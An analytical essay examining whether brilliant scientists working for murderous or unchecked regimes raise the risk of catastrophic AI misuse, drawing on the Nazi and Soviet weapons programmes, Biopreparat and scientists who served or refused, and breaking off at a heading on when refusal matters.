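# Whether Evil Regimes Employing Brilliant Scientists on AI Raises the Danger of Catastrophic Misuse

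## The worry and the argument behind it

A government willing to kill on a large scale becomes more dangerous when it can build better weapons, and building them takes scientists. The worry about artificial intelligence (AI) is that a murderous or unchecked state with many first-rate researchers could build something worse than the atomic bomb, and would use it. "Evil regime" here means a government willing to inflict mass harm for its ends, with no internal body able to stop it. "Talent" means scientists and engineers who can do original work at or near the frontier of a field. "Catastrophic misuse" means the deliberate use of a technology that kills very many people or subjects a large population to lasting tyranny.

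The worry took its modern form in 1939, as a fear that Hitler had the scientists who had discovered nuclear fission. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, who found in December 1938 that uranium struck by neutrons seemed to turn into much lighter elements, were nuclear chemists at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry in Berlin, according to the American Institute of Physics. Lise Meitner, the physicist who had begun the work with them, had escaped from Berlin five months earlier, but Germany still had the chemists and the industry that might exploit their discovery. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* describes alarm in the United States, especially among recent refugees from Europe, that Nazi Germany seemed to be ahead in an arms race that had only just become imaginable. In April 1939 the chemist Paul Harteck told the German War Office that nuclear explosives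 would give the first country to use them "an unsurpassable advantage". Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, which noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines, brought the fear to the American government's attention.

The Manhattan Project was the secret American wartime programme that designed and built the first atomic bombs. The United States dropped two of them on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* reports that more than 200,000 people had died as a direct result by the end of that year.

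Leslie Groves, the general in charge, later said that without proof to the contrary the Americans had to assume that "the most competent German scientists and engineers" were at work, with the full support of their government and the full capacity of German industry. The Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes the remark in its account of the German programme. The fear was reasonable given what anyone could know in 1939, but Germany turned out to have put only some of those people on the project, without the full backing of its government or industry. When it surrendered in May 1945, its researchers were still struggling to start a chain reaction in a reactor, which Enrico Fermi had done in Chicago in December 1942.

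Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) is a strong statement of the worry in its present form. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on the team that studied how to make AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. He writes that a dictator who wielded superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best human minds, "would command concentrated power unlike any we've ever seen". He argues that billions of automated scientists would squeeze decades of military progress into a few years. A lead of one to three years could then matter as much as the technological edge of the American-led coalition over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. At home, he argues, robot police that obeyed only the dictator would remove the threat of coups and revolts.

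Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar case in January 2026. He imagines a "country of geniuses" appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, with 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that a competent official would probably call this the "single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century, possibly ever".

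Both writers have China chiefly in mind, though whether "evil" fits its government, or any present government, is disputed. Aschenbrenner's 2024 judgment that Chinese models matched the second tier of American laboratories at best is now out of date. In March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 39 points (2.7%) on one ranking, down from more than 300 points in May 2023, according to Fortune's (2026) report on Stanford's annual survey of the field. About 37% of the world's top AI researchers now work in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

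### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly the nodes of an artificial neural network affect one another. The weights are set during training, when the network makes a prediction about an example and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This process repeats over a huge amount of text, images and other data.

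The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work of building an AI model into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips then process large amounts of data for weeks or months to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers make the base model useful by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding it for answers that human raters prefer or that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. Post-training needs fewer chips than pre-training but a lot of labour. Since January 2025, more of the gains have come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

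Building AI takes compute (the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems), data, algorithms and people. The algorithms include the design of the network, the training method, and the many choices about what to try and at what size. People invent them but need compute to find out whether they work. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' spending on research compute went into the final runs that produced released models. The shares were 9.6% at OpenAI and, at two Chinese companies, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. A rival who learns which experiments succeeded could in principle avoid much of that spending, but with only three companies and wide error bars, Denain and Wu found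 no firm evidence that followers do.

Staff cost less than chips. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on research compute, out of a total of $312 million, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research compute over the first three quarters. These figures don't show which of the two limits progress, because the smaller expense can still be the scarcer resource. The two are also becoming harder to separate. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs on their own, was doubling roughly every month.

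Training an AI model produces a file of weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without training it again. A model can also be partly copied through distillation, which means training another model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation helps others catch up, but it cannot push the frontier forward, since it needs a stronger model to learn from. Stealing the weights gives a spy the finished product, unlike stealing the design of a uranium weapon in 1945. That spy would still have needed enriched uranium, and making enough for one bomb had taken years of extremely expensive work at Oak Ridge.

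### The five premises

The argument from evil regimes and brilliant scientists to catastrophe needs five claims:

1. Evil regimes exist or will arise, and able scientists work for them.
2. Such regimes can turn talent into working technology.
3. Talent is a key bottleneck in AI.
4. The resulting AI could do more harm than the weapons of past wars.
5. The regime would use it so, and nothing would stop it.

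Someone could deny any one of these steps and accept the rest. Nazi Germany is the standard proof that able scientists will work for a monstrous government, but its uranium programme shows that employing them doesn't guarantee working technology. A government's "conversion" is how much working technology it gets from the talent it employs. Germany's was very poor on the bomb, though it led the world in rockets and jet aircraft. Any general claim about how well dictatorships use scientists has to fit both facts.

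The scientists matter to this argument only if talent is the bottleneck in AI development, meaning the input whose shortage limits output most. If chips are the bottleneck instead, an evil regime with powerful AI may be just as frightening, but its scientists would not be the reason, and a policy aimed at them would not address the danger.

The two most forceful statements of the worry rely mainly on factors other than scientific talent. Aschenbrenner's path for China is to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms", which would take power stations, domestically made chips and espionage. Talent plays a smaller role. China would need engineers to run enormous training jobs, and Aschenbrenner thinks Chinese engineers have shown that they can. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls chips and the tools for making them "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI" and would stop selling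 both to China. One can accept everything Aschenbrenner and Amodei say about dictators and AI and still doubt that brilliant scientists are what to worry about.

But skilled researchers can sometimes make up for a shortage of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose researchers devised training methods and network designs that save computing power, though it also notes that richer rivals can test more ideas because tests need chips. How much talent matters probably also depends on how far the field has developed. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) argue that the United States could have spent 40% of its national income on nuclear weapons in 1932 and still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew how to split the problem into pieces that engineers could work on at the same time. Once a problem can be split this way, more money speeds up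 the work, but until then progress depends on a few exceptional people. Levin and Maas thought that work on AI of human-level generality had most likely not reached that point in 2020, which would favour talent as the bottleneck. Companies have since spent far more on larger training runs, and that spending has plainly led to a good deal of progress.

The last two premises concern harm. Amodei thinks AI could be worse than earlier instruments of tyranny mainly because it could replace the people autocracies now need to carry out their orders. People often have limits to how inhumane they will be, while drones and surveillance software would have none. If he is right, AI weakens one of the few internal restraints on such governments. It does not follow that they would attack other countries. A state that brutalizes its own people may still be cautious abroad, so the argument is stronger for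 lasting tyranny over a regime's own population than for mass killing beyond its borders. Amodei also fears democracies with advanced AI, which he ranks second on his list of dangerous actors, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies.

The conclusion depends on all five premises being true. Somebody who thinks each premise is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should think all five are about 33% likely to be true together (0.8 to the fifth power). At 50% each, the figure drops to about 3%, which is still a high probability for a catastrophe. The argument therefore gives reason to worry even if each premise is fairly doubtful, but it fails if any one of them is false.

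### More dangerous than what?

People who say that talent "raises the danger" seldom specify what they are comparing against. The alternative might be the same regime without the scientists, because they went into banking or never trained as researchers. Or it might be the same scientists working elsewhere, such as in San Francisco instead of Hangzhou. The first comparison isolates what the scientists add to the regime. The second is closer to the choice facing a scientist with two job offers or an official deciding on a visa, and it has to count whatever the scientists would do in the other place.

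The two comparisons can give opposite answers. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born Jewish physicist, settled in Britain and went on to work on the Allied bomb. If Germany had kept him and put him on its own project, it would have been more dangerous than the same Germany without him, because the project would have gained a first-rate theorist. But it may well have been less dangerous than what actually happened, if the measure is deaths from atomic bombs in the 1940s. The German project was so far from a weapon that one more theorist would hardly have rescued it, while the American one might have finished later without his work. Nobody could have known this in 1939, and a Nazi bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one might outweigh everything else. According to Time's history of the Einstein letter, so many scientists fled that Germany ran short of the minds it needed, and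 refugees such as Fermi and Emilio Segrè joined the Manhattan Project.

With AI, the second comparison is further complicated because ideas spread. If a researcher's discovery in San Francisco reaches China within months through publication, distillation or theft, then moving the researcher to San Francisco has denied the regime less than it seems. Researchers may also be replaceable. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes chips run models fast, argued in a September 2026 post that if Liu slacked off, or even sabotaged the work, other companies' models would still develop. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translates the post, in which Liu also expresses the Western fear in reverse, especially not wanting Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. If Liu is right about being replaceable, one resignation changes little under either comparison, though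 a thousand would change more.

Recent migration figures suggest that fewer Chinese researchers will work abroad. About 90% of those who came to the United States for a doctorate have stayed long term, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that America still keeps the top Chinese AI researchers it already has. But more of the able ones now seem to be never leaving China, though the data are limited. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the United States still has more AI talent than any other country, but that the number of AI researchers and developers of all nationalities moving there has dropped 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone.

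## Which regimes count as evil for this question

Where AI researchers work matters only if some governments are much more dangerous employers than others. In this report, a regime therefore counts as evil if it is willing to inflict mass harm and has no court, legislature, army command or other internal body able to stop it. It doesn't matter what the government calls itself or whose side it takes.

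Most related labels describe only part of what "evil" means here. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by David Althaus and others, borrows a scale from the political scientist Juan Linz that runs from liberal democracy through authoritarianism to totalitarianism. An authoritarian government concentrates power in one leader or party but leaves people some private life. A totalitarian one also mobilises the population, imposes complete ideological control and eliminates almost all private life. Authoritarian governments mostly lack internal restraint, but many have no wish to kill on a large scale. "Hostile" and "rival" describe a relation between two governments. Stalin's Soviet Union was an American ally from 1941 to 1945, while Japan was America's chief rival in semiconductors in the 1980s, when no sensible observer thought it was preparing a massacre.

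A government can pass one test and fail the other. A leader who would gladly kill a million people is much less dangerous if the generals can refuse his orders and a court can remove him. It is not enough that they can advise him. The economist Bryan Caplan points out in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that Hitler's generals favoured a less aggressive foreign policy but could not impose one. An unrestrained ruler who wishes nobody harm is safe only until that ruler changes or dies.

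### Where the willingness comes from

One explanation is the personality of leaders. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes malevolence using four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating people to gain power or wealth), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Its evidence is mainly biographical. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. Hitler ordered the July 1944 plotters hanged with piano wire and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film of it over and over. The paper also cites studies in which people with these traits were more inclined to support political violence, though those studies could not survey dictators like Stalin.

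Althaus and Baumann acknowledge weaknesses in the case for blaming atrocities on leaders' personalities. Biographers look for cruelty in leaders who did great harm and may overlook it in those who did good. Lawless countries favour people who are ready to murder their rivals, so lawlessness may produce both the leader and the killing. Althaus and Baumann even think that fanatical ideologies have plausibly mattered much more than personality, and they study personality partly because so many people already work against those ideologies.

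The later essay discusses ideology, specifically a "fanatical triad" of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a readiness to use any means, including violence. As evidence, it counts 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, for a total of 266 million deaths. The ten deadliest account for 68% of the deaths, and in the essay's assessment fanaticism was a major driver of eight of them. Fanatical actors of every kind were responsible for 69% of deaths from mass violence. By type of government, totalitarian regimes account for 60%, authoritarian ones for 30% and democracies for less than 3%.

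The regime figures in *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* are easier to trust than the motive figures, because its writers, who say they aren't historians, decided for themselves which killers were fanatics. A discussion under the essay shows how broadly that word can be applied. A Chinese-Indonesian doctoral student raised the anti-communist massacres of 1965–66 in Indonesia, which killed between 500,000 and 1 million people with American encouragement and intelligence support. A co-author replied that fanatical anti-communism had largely driven such Cold War atrocities, especially on the American side. If any large massacre counts as evidence that its backers were fanatics, the theory that fanaticism drives massacres risks being true by definition.

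The political theorist Hannah Arendt argues in *Ideology and Terror* that the killing comes from the system. An ordinary tyrant uses terror to crush opponents, while a totalitarian movement uses it to carry out what it believes is a law of nature, such as the survival of the fittest race, or a law of history, such as the victory of one class. Such a law has no end point, so after eliminating one category of people the movement has to find another. Her best evidence, given in a preface to *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, is that Stalin began his great purges in 1934, after his former opponents had confessed their errors and he had told a party congress that there was, it seemed, "no one to fight".

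She had only two full cases, Germany and the Soviet Union, and the records were much fuller for Germany, whose defeat left a huge number of documents. For the Soviet Union she relied heavily on defectors and eyewitnesses, along with the Smolensk Archive, about 200,000 pages of captured party papers that give no reliable number of purge victims.

In Caplan's simpler account, totalitarian rulers want to remake human beings, but people don't want to change, so the rulers have to threaten them. They make the threats credible by carrying them out on a massive scale. The regime imprisons or murders people who can't comply, such as aristocrats, who can't change the class they were born into. Caplan thinks the rulers needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power.

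Repression eased after Stalin and Mao died, which is evidence against a purely structural account. Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives soon after Mao's death. If the system required the killing, it should have continued. Official doctrine doesn't explain the change either, because Khrushchev was broadly as much a Marxist-Leninist as Stalin. This is the best evidence that individual rulers matter, though it comes from only two successions. Caplan's explanation combines personality and belief. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, he argues that revolutions select for "bloodthirsty risk-taking true believers", so prospects are bleak until the founding generation has died.

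### Hard cases

Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union both qualify easily. Caplan gives estimates of 25 million civilians killed by the Nazis and 20 million by the Soviets, but thinks the true Soviet figure was probably higher than the Nazi one. Most of the Nazis' victims lived in occupied countries, while most of the Soviets' were their own citizens, so somebody worried about attacks abroad should treat the two regimes differently. Arendt notes that the Nazis never revoked the Weimar constitution and that Stalin ignored his own constitution of 1936. A constitution is therefore not enough to count as an internal restraint, which requires somebody who can say no to the government and be obeyed.

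The wartime United States is much harder to classify. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed about 100,000 people, most of them civilians. The atomic bombs followed in August. The American government was plainly willing to inflict mass harm for its ends. It escapes the label because it had elections, courts and a Congress that controlled spending, but neither the courts nor Congress tried to stop the bombing, and only a few members of Congress knew that the atomic bomb existed before it was used.

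The definition could count only harm that has no excuse. The philosopher Claudia Card defines evils as "reasonably foreseeable intolerable harms produced by inexcusable wrongs", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013). But the answer would then depend on whether shortening the war excused the bombing, and people still disagree about that. It is probably better to leave excuses out and accept that the definition classifies governments by how dangerous they are, not by how guilty they are. Even then it is an imperfect guide to danger, since the only country that has used atomic bombs in war was a democracy.

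Secrecy also makes it harder to decide which regimes count as evil. The author who replied about Indonesia argued that liberal democracies commit atrocities by getting around their own safeguards, and that the CIA hid its Cold War operations from Congress for this reason. This is a fair defence of liberal institutions, as the author intended, because the United States later declassified the documents. But it also implies that part of a government with such safeguards can operate without restraint for years.

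Apartheid South Africa ran a secret chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, from 1981 under an army doctor, Wouter Basson. Witnesses told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1998 that its scientists had made poisons for assassinations and worked on a vaccine to make black women infertile. Parliament, courts and contested elections restrained the government, but they protected the people who could use them, and the black majority had no vote. It is also unclear whether the government was "willing to inflict mass harm", because the programme never caused mass deaths and the fertility research produced no usable vaccine. One could reasonably call the regime evil for what it tried to do, or say that the evidence supports only a willingness to murder opponents and oppress a majority.

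King Leopold II of Belgium is a clearer example of the same problem. A government's institutions at home don't determine how much restraint it faces elsewhere. Leopold was a constitutional monarch in Belgium but the absolute ruler of the Congo Free State, where greed drove one of the ten deadliest atrocities listed in the fanaticism essay.

A captured democracy qualifies once the capture is complete, but that date is hard to determine. Hitler took office lawfully in January 1933 with help from conservative politicians who thought they could control him, and by the late summer of 1934 nobody could. The definition clearly excludes the Germany of 1932 and includes that of 1935, but it is hard to apply to the months between, when German officials and scientists had to decide whether to stay.

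### The dispute over present governments

Well-informed people have badly misjudged governments of their own time. In 1966 Arendt wrote that Mao was "not a killer by instinct" and that, after the bloodshed of the first years, his rule had involved no massacres of innocent people. By Caplan's figures, about 30 million people had starved in the Great Leap Forward, which had ended several years earlier. Arendt did warn that outsiders knew even less about China than they had known about Russia in the thirties. Althaus and Baumann quote Churchill and Truman as saying they thought they could trust Stalin, though both leaders may have had political reasons for saying so.

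Applying the label too freely can also do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of George W. Bush, who called Iraq, Iran and North Korea an "axis of evil" and probably made peaceful relations with them less likely. Arendt wanted people to use "totalitarian" sparingly because she thought total domination was the only form of government with which others could not coexist. If a label implies that coexistence is impossible, applying it by mistake can help start a war.

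*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* identifies only three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. The essay puts Russia and China in a broader group with some worrying tendencies. The word "willing" fits Russia's government better than China's, since Russia's government eliminates political opponents, started a war that has killed hundreds of thousands of people, and has made nuclear threats.

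One argument for calling China's regime evil is that little restrains its leaders. Xi Jinping's government abolished presidential term limits in 2018, and no court or legislature can overrule the party leadership. As evidence that the regime is willing to do serious harm, critics point to Xinjiang, where the UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims may amount to crimes against humanity. China's government denies the abuses and says the camps provide vocational training to prevent extremism.

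People on the other side argue that China's rulers are not fanatics. The essay credits the Communist Party with replacing Mao's fanaticism with a pragmatic technocracy that lifted a billion people out of poverty. By its guess, 5–25% of the party's 100 million members are true believers. It also cites a survey analysis in which 40% of members believed in feng shui, which is hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism. Caplan also thinks China moved from totalitarian to authoritarian rule after Mao. This is decent evidence about motives, but careerists can carry out orders too, and Caplan notes that many people joined 20th-century totalitarian parties for the economic benefits.

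Much of the disagreement is about what "mass harm" covers. If it means killing millions of people, China's government has not done that since Mao. If it includes holding a large population under lasting tyranny, China's government qualifies, but so do dozens of others, including several American allies. Many people who call China's government evil have the broader meaning in mind, while many who object are thinking of mass killers like Hitler.

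### A vicious successor

Suppose a democracy builds an AI system that can watch a whole population and direct armed drones. The law forbids its use at home, and independent judges enforce the law. Twelve years later an extremist party wins an election, replaces the judges and repeals the law. The new government inherits the model weights, data centres, drones and trained staff, but not the restraint, which depended largely on the judges it replaced.

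Nazi Germany inherited scientists and research institutions from earlier governments. The Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry, where Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission, opened in 1912. The scientists whom refugees feared in 1939 had mostly trained under the Kaiser or the Weimar Republic, neither of which had trained them to serve Hitler.

A list of safe and unsafe states may therefore go out of date, while the capability may last for decades. If a democracy has a 1% chance of capture each year, the chance over 30 years is about 26%. At 0.1% a year, it is about 3%. Nobody knows the true figure, and no state has zero risk of turning vicious, but sorting states still has some value because some are more likely to turn vicious than others. The fanaticism essay argues that an autocrat who wants totalitarian rule need only strengthen machinery that already exists, while somebody who captures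 a democracy must first dismantle a system of checks.

The amount of warning would depend on where the willingness comes from. A fanatical movement usually takes years to grow and states its aims openly, as Hitler did in *Mein Kampf*. A malevolent individual can hide their aims and might become the leader of an ordinary party.

A less evil government can also inherit a worse one's weapons, as Khrushchev inherited Stalin's nuclear weapons. F. W. de Klerk, who became president of South Africa in 1989, inherited six atomic bombs from earlier apartheid governments and had his officials dismantle them. But a decent successor can undo a capability only by coming to power before anyone has used it. Totalitarian states have typically fallen through war, resistance or failed succession, according to *Stable totalitarianism*. Caplan thought that better surveillance alone would do little to make such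 regimes last longer, because the real threat to them came from secret sceptics within the party. He most feared technology that would help a regime choose heirs as ruthless as its founders.

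## Why able scientists serve such regimes, and when they refuse

Caplan thought totalitarian rulers feared secret sceptics within their own parties. Those rulers also employed scientists who had doubts, and most of these scientists did the work anyway. Their reasons were mostly ordinary, and scientists in democracies have given the same reasons for building the same weapons.

### Reasons for serving

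Scientists can disapprove of a regime and still work for it out of patriotism. After Germany surrendered, the Allies held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. When they heard about Hiroshima, Walther Gerlach, the chief administrator of German nuclear research, went to his bedroom and sobbed. In German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, the physicist Werner Heisenberg tells Otto Hahn that Gerlach, alone among the prisoners, had truly hoped Germany would win. Heisenberg says Gerlach knew of the Nazis' crimes and disapproved of them, but felt he was working for Germany. Hahn replies that he loved his country too, and had hoped for its defeat for that reason. Hahn had still gone on studying fissionable materials in Germany, but he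 played no important part in the weapons research.

Andrei Sakharov, who did much of the scientific work behind the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, explained in unusual detail why he worked on it. He turned down invitations to join the atomic project in 1946 and 1947, according to AIP's *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, because he didn't want to leave fundamental physics or his teacher, Igor Tamm. In June 1948 the authorities assigned Tamm to the hydrogen bomb, and Sakharov came with him. In memoirs quoted in AIP's *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he wrote that nobody asked whether he wanted to take part and that he had "no real choice in the matter", but that the energy he brought to the work was his own. The chance to do "superb physics" was one reason, though not the main one, since he could have found another problem to amuse him. His main reason was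 an "inner certainty that this work was indispensable". He thought it kept the peace by deterring the other side.

Sakharov also believed in communism. He mourned Stalin in 1953, although he knew a great deal about the arrests of innocent people, the torture and the starvation. He later thought that he had been creating "an illusory world to justify myself", because he had given so much to the cause. If he was right, his belief was partly a result of the work, and a regime doesn't need to recruit scientists who already believe in it if working for it can convince them. He eventually compared the Soviet state to a cancer cell, but only after it had acquired hydrogen bombs.

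The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov called his position in the 1940s and 1950s practically a mirror image of that of Edward Teller, who championed the American hydrogen bomb. Bill Patrick, who developed biological weapons for the United States until President Nixon ended the programme in 1969, told NOVA's *Interviews with Biowarriors* that he and his colleagues had thought the work patriotic and that he had done it "without any qualms". An evil regime can therefore staff a weapons programme with people much like those who work on such programmes elsewhere.

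Scientific curiosity doesn't depend on the employer. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, asked colleagues why they stayed once Germany was no longer a nuclear threat. He writes in *Rotblat Account* that they most often said they wanted to find out whether the calculations would prove correct.

Scientists can even propose a weapon that the generals don't want, for the sake of careers and funding. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, read Western work on molecular genetics in the 1960s and early 1970s and saw that it had military uses. The military leaders were sceptical, but he persuaded them, according to a review of a Soviet weapons scientist's memoir in The New York Review of Books. He also obtained the equivalent of about $100 million for a new institute. Sakharov had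 not asked for rewards, but he received membership of the Academy at 32 and three gold medals as a Hero of Socialist Labour, according to *Patriotic Work* in the London Review of Books.

Stalin's secret police also locked scientists up and put them to work in laboratories that prisoners called sharashkas. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, arrested in 1937, led a team of fellow prisoners that designed the Tu-2, a successful wartime bomber. Sergei Korolev, who later ran the Soviet space programme, joined that team after months in a gold-mining camp. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn was a prisoner at Marfino, a sharashka in Moscow where inmates worked on scrambling telephone speech, and he set his novel *The First Circle* in one like it. Prisoners ate much better in a sharashka than in the camps, and the guards could always send them back. The novel's hero turns down a job in cryptography and is on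 his way to the camps by the end.

Prisoners designed the Tu-2 bomber, which shows that compulsion can produce good engineering. Their jailers could tell whether they were trying by checking whether the plane flew as specified. It is much harder to tell whether a theorist has run out of ideas or is withholding them.

### Biopreparat

Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front, combined nearly all of these motives. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. General Ogarkov began setting up the network in 1973.

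Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, was enormous, though witnesses disagree about how many people worked there. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, put the staff at 25,000 in the 1980s. Ken Alibek, its first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, told the US Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities. In *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (1998), he said that was just over half of the whole Soviet programme, which employed more than 60,000 people. He also said the programme had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons each of plague and smallpox. In 1979 a military plant at Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax over the city, killing between 66 and 105 people, and officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

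The authorities told their scientists that the Americans were using the treaty to hide their own biological weapons programme. In Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, Alibek says he "strongly believed" this until he toured the American sites in December 1991 and found them abandoned. A general had threatened to fire members of the delegation if they found no evidence of an American programme. Alibek reported that there wasn't one, resigned, and fled to the United States with his family in 1992. He came to think that the most senior officials must have known the truth all along and had lied to give the scientists a sense of urgency.

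The physicists at Los Alamos had also wrongly feared that an enemy was ahead of them, but theirs was an honest mistake. The Soviet leadership could create the same fear by lying, because its scientists had no way to check. Christopher Davis, a British intelligence officer who helped debrief Pasechnik and inspected the Soviet sites in 1991, recalls in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that he thought some of the staff he met probably didn't know that the treaty banning biological weapons existed.

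Alibek had motives besides fear of America. He was a physician who had sworn to do no harm, and he could not work out how to reconcile that oath with "the pleasure I derived from research". *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes a salary equal to a government minister's, though the perks and influence mattered more to him. In 1988 three colonels asked him how long it would take to prepare enough anthrax to arm long-range missiles. He did the sums on a notepad and told them ten to fourteen days. The cities the missiles would hit were "abstract concepts" to him, and he doesn't remember giving a moment's thought to having just sketched, with the colonels, a plan to kill millions.

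He later told NOVA that he had tried not to be involved but couldn't get out. This is hard to reconcile with his memoir, in which he applies to run a new anthrax plant in Kazakhstan and is thrilled when his weapons tests succeed. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported other doubts about his reliability and his attempts to profit from the fear of bioterrorism, though officials still valued his account of the Soviet programme. What he admits to his own discredit is probably more trustworthy than his excuses.

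Leaving could be dangerous. Alibek tells of a colleague, Markin, an engineer expert at disguising waste from the germ factories. Markin asked to retire to the collective farm where his mother lived, saying he was no traitor and only wanted to live peacefully. The KGB, the Soviet security service, kept watch on him. Some time later, Alibek's superior gleefully reported that Markin had got drunk, gone swimming and never come back. Alibek asked whether it was murder and got no answer.

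In the mid-1970s, the Soviet authorities offered the physicist Pasechnik his own institute in Leningrad. He expected to build a centre for basic research and learned what it was for only once the laboratory was running, according to The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*. By his own account, he learned the programme's aims from top-secret documents and found out that it broke a treaty only after he had defected. Urban (1993), in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, reports that "disgust" with work on antibiotic-resistant plague led Pasechnik to defect during a business trip to Britain in October 1989. Many of his colleagues felt no such disgust and told him that they had a high-paid job and saw no reason to change it.

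Pasechnik's information had a much larger effect than the loss of his labour. In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow protested jointly. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, shows from internal papers that Soviet leaders still decided to keep hiding the programme. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious than before. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted to the programme and banned it in April 1992. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, so Pasechnik doesn't deserve all the credit, but without him Western governments would have had much less to protest about.

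### People who said no

The most famous story of nuclear physicists refusing to build a bomb is probably false. At Farm Hall, Heisenberg's protégé Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said that Germany had no bomb because the physicists "didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn said he didn't believe that. Erich Bagge, who had worked on separating uranium isotopes, thought it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of all of them. He recalled that at a meeting in September 1939 the physicist Walther Bothe had stood up and said, "Gentlemen, it must be done."

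Bernstein and Cassidy point out in *Bomb Apologetics* that Weizsäcker himself had suggested a bomb fuel to the German army in 1940. Max von Laue, who was at Farm Hall but had done no fission research, wrote in 1959 that the others had worked out their version of events over meals, and that he had not heard anyone mention "any ethical point of view". The Germans had decided that a bomb was not feasible during the war, which is different from refusing to build one, so Germany is not an example of scientists' consciences holding back a regime.

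In 1943 the British invited Lise Meitner to join their team at Los Alamos, and she declined, saying she would have nothing to do with a bomb. She was living in neutral Sweden and had little to fear from refusing. Her nephew Otto Frisch, who had worked out the physics of fission with her, went to Los Alamos, and there is no evidence that her absence delayed the work.

Rotblat joined the Allied project because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. In March 1944, by his account, he heard General Groves say over dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. He left on Christmas Eve, after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and the Americans tested one less than seven months later. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, relays an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British partly pushed him out,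 because a dispute over French scientists had made it awkward to have a Polish citizen on their team. Wellerstein doesn't doubt Rotblat's convictions, but the departure is a less clear example of refusal on principle than the legend suggests.

Emigration from Germany moved far more talent than either of these, but most of the emigrants had not refused to serve. They were forced out after the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish academics in 1933. James Franck, a Nobel laureate whose war service exempted him from dismissal, was among the exceptions. He resigned in protest and later worked on the Manhattan Project. According to an account of the German project in The New York Review of Books, the army offered Peter Debye, the Dutch director of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics, a choice in 1939 between war work and leaving the country. He left, and the army kept the institute.

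### When refusal matters

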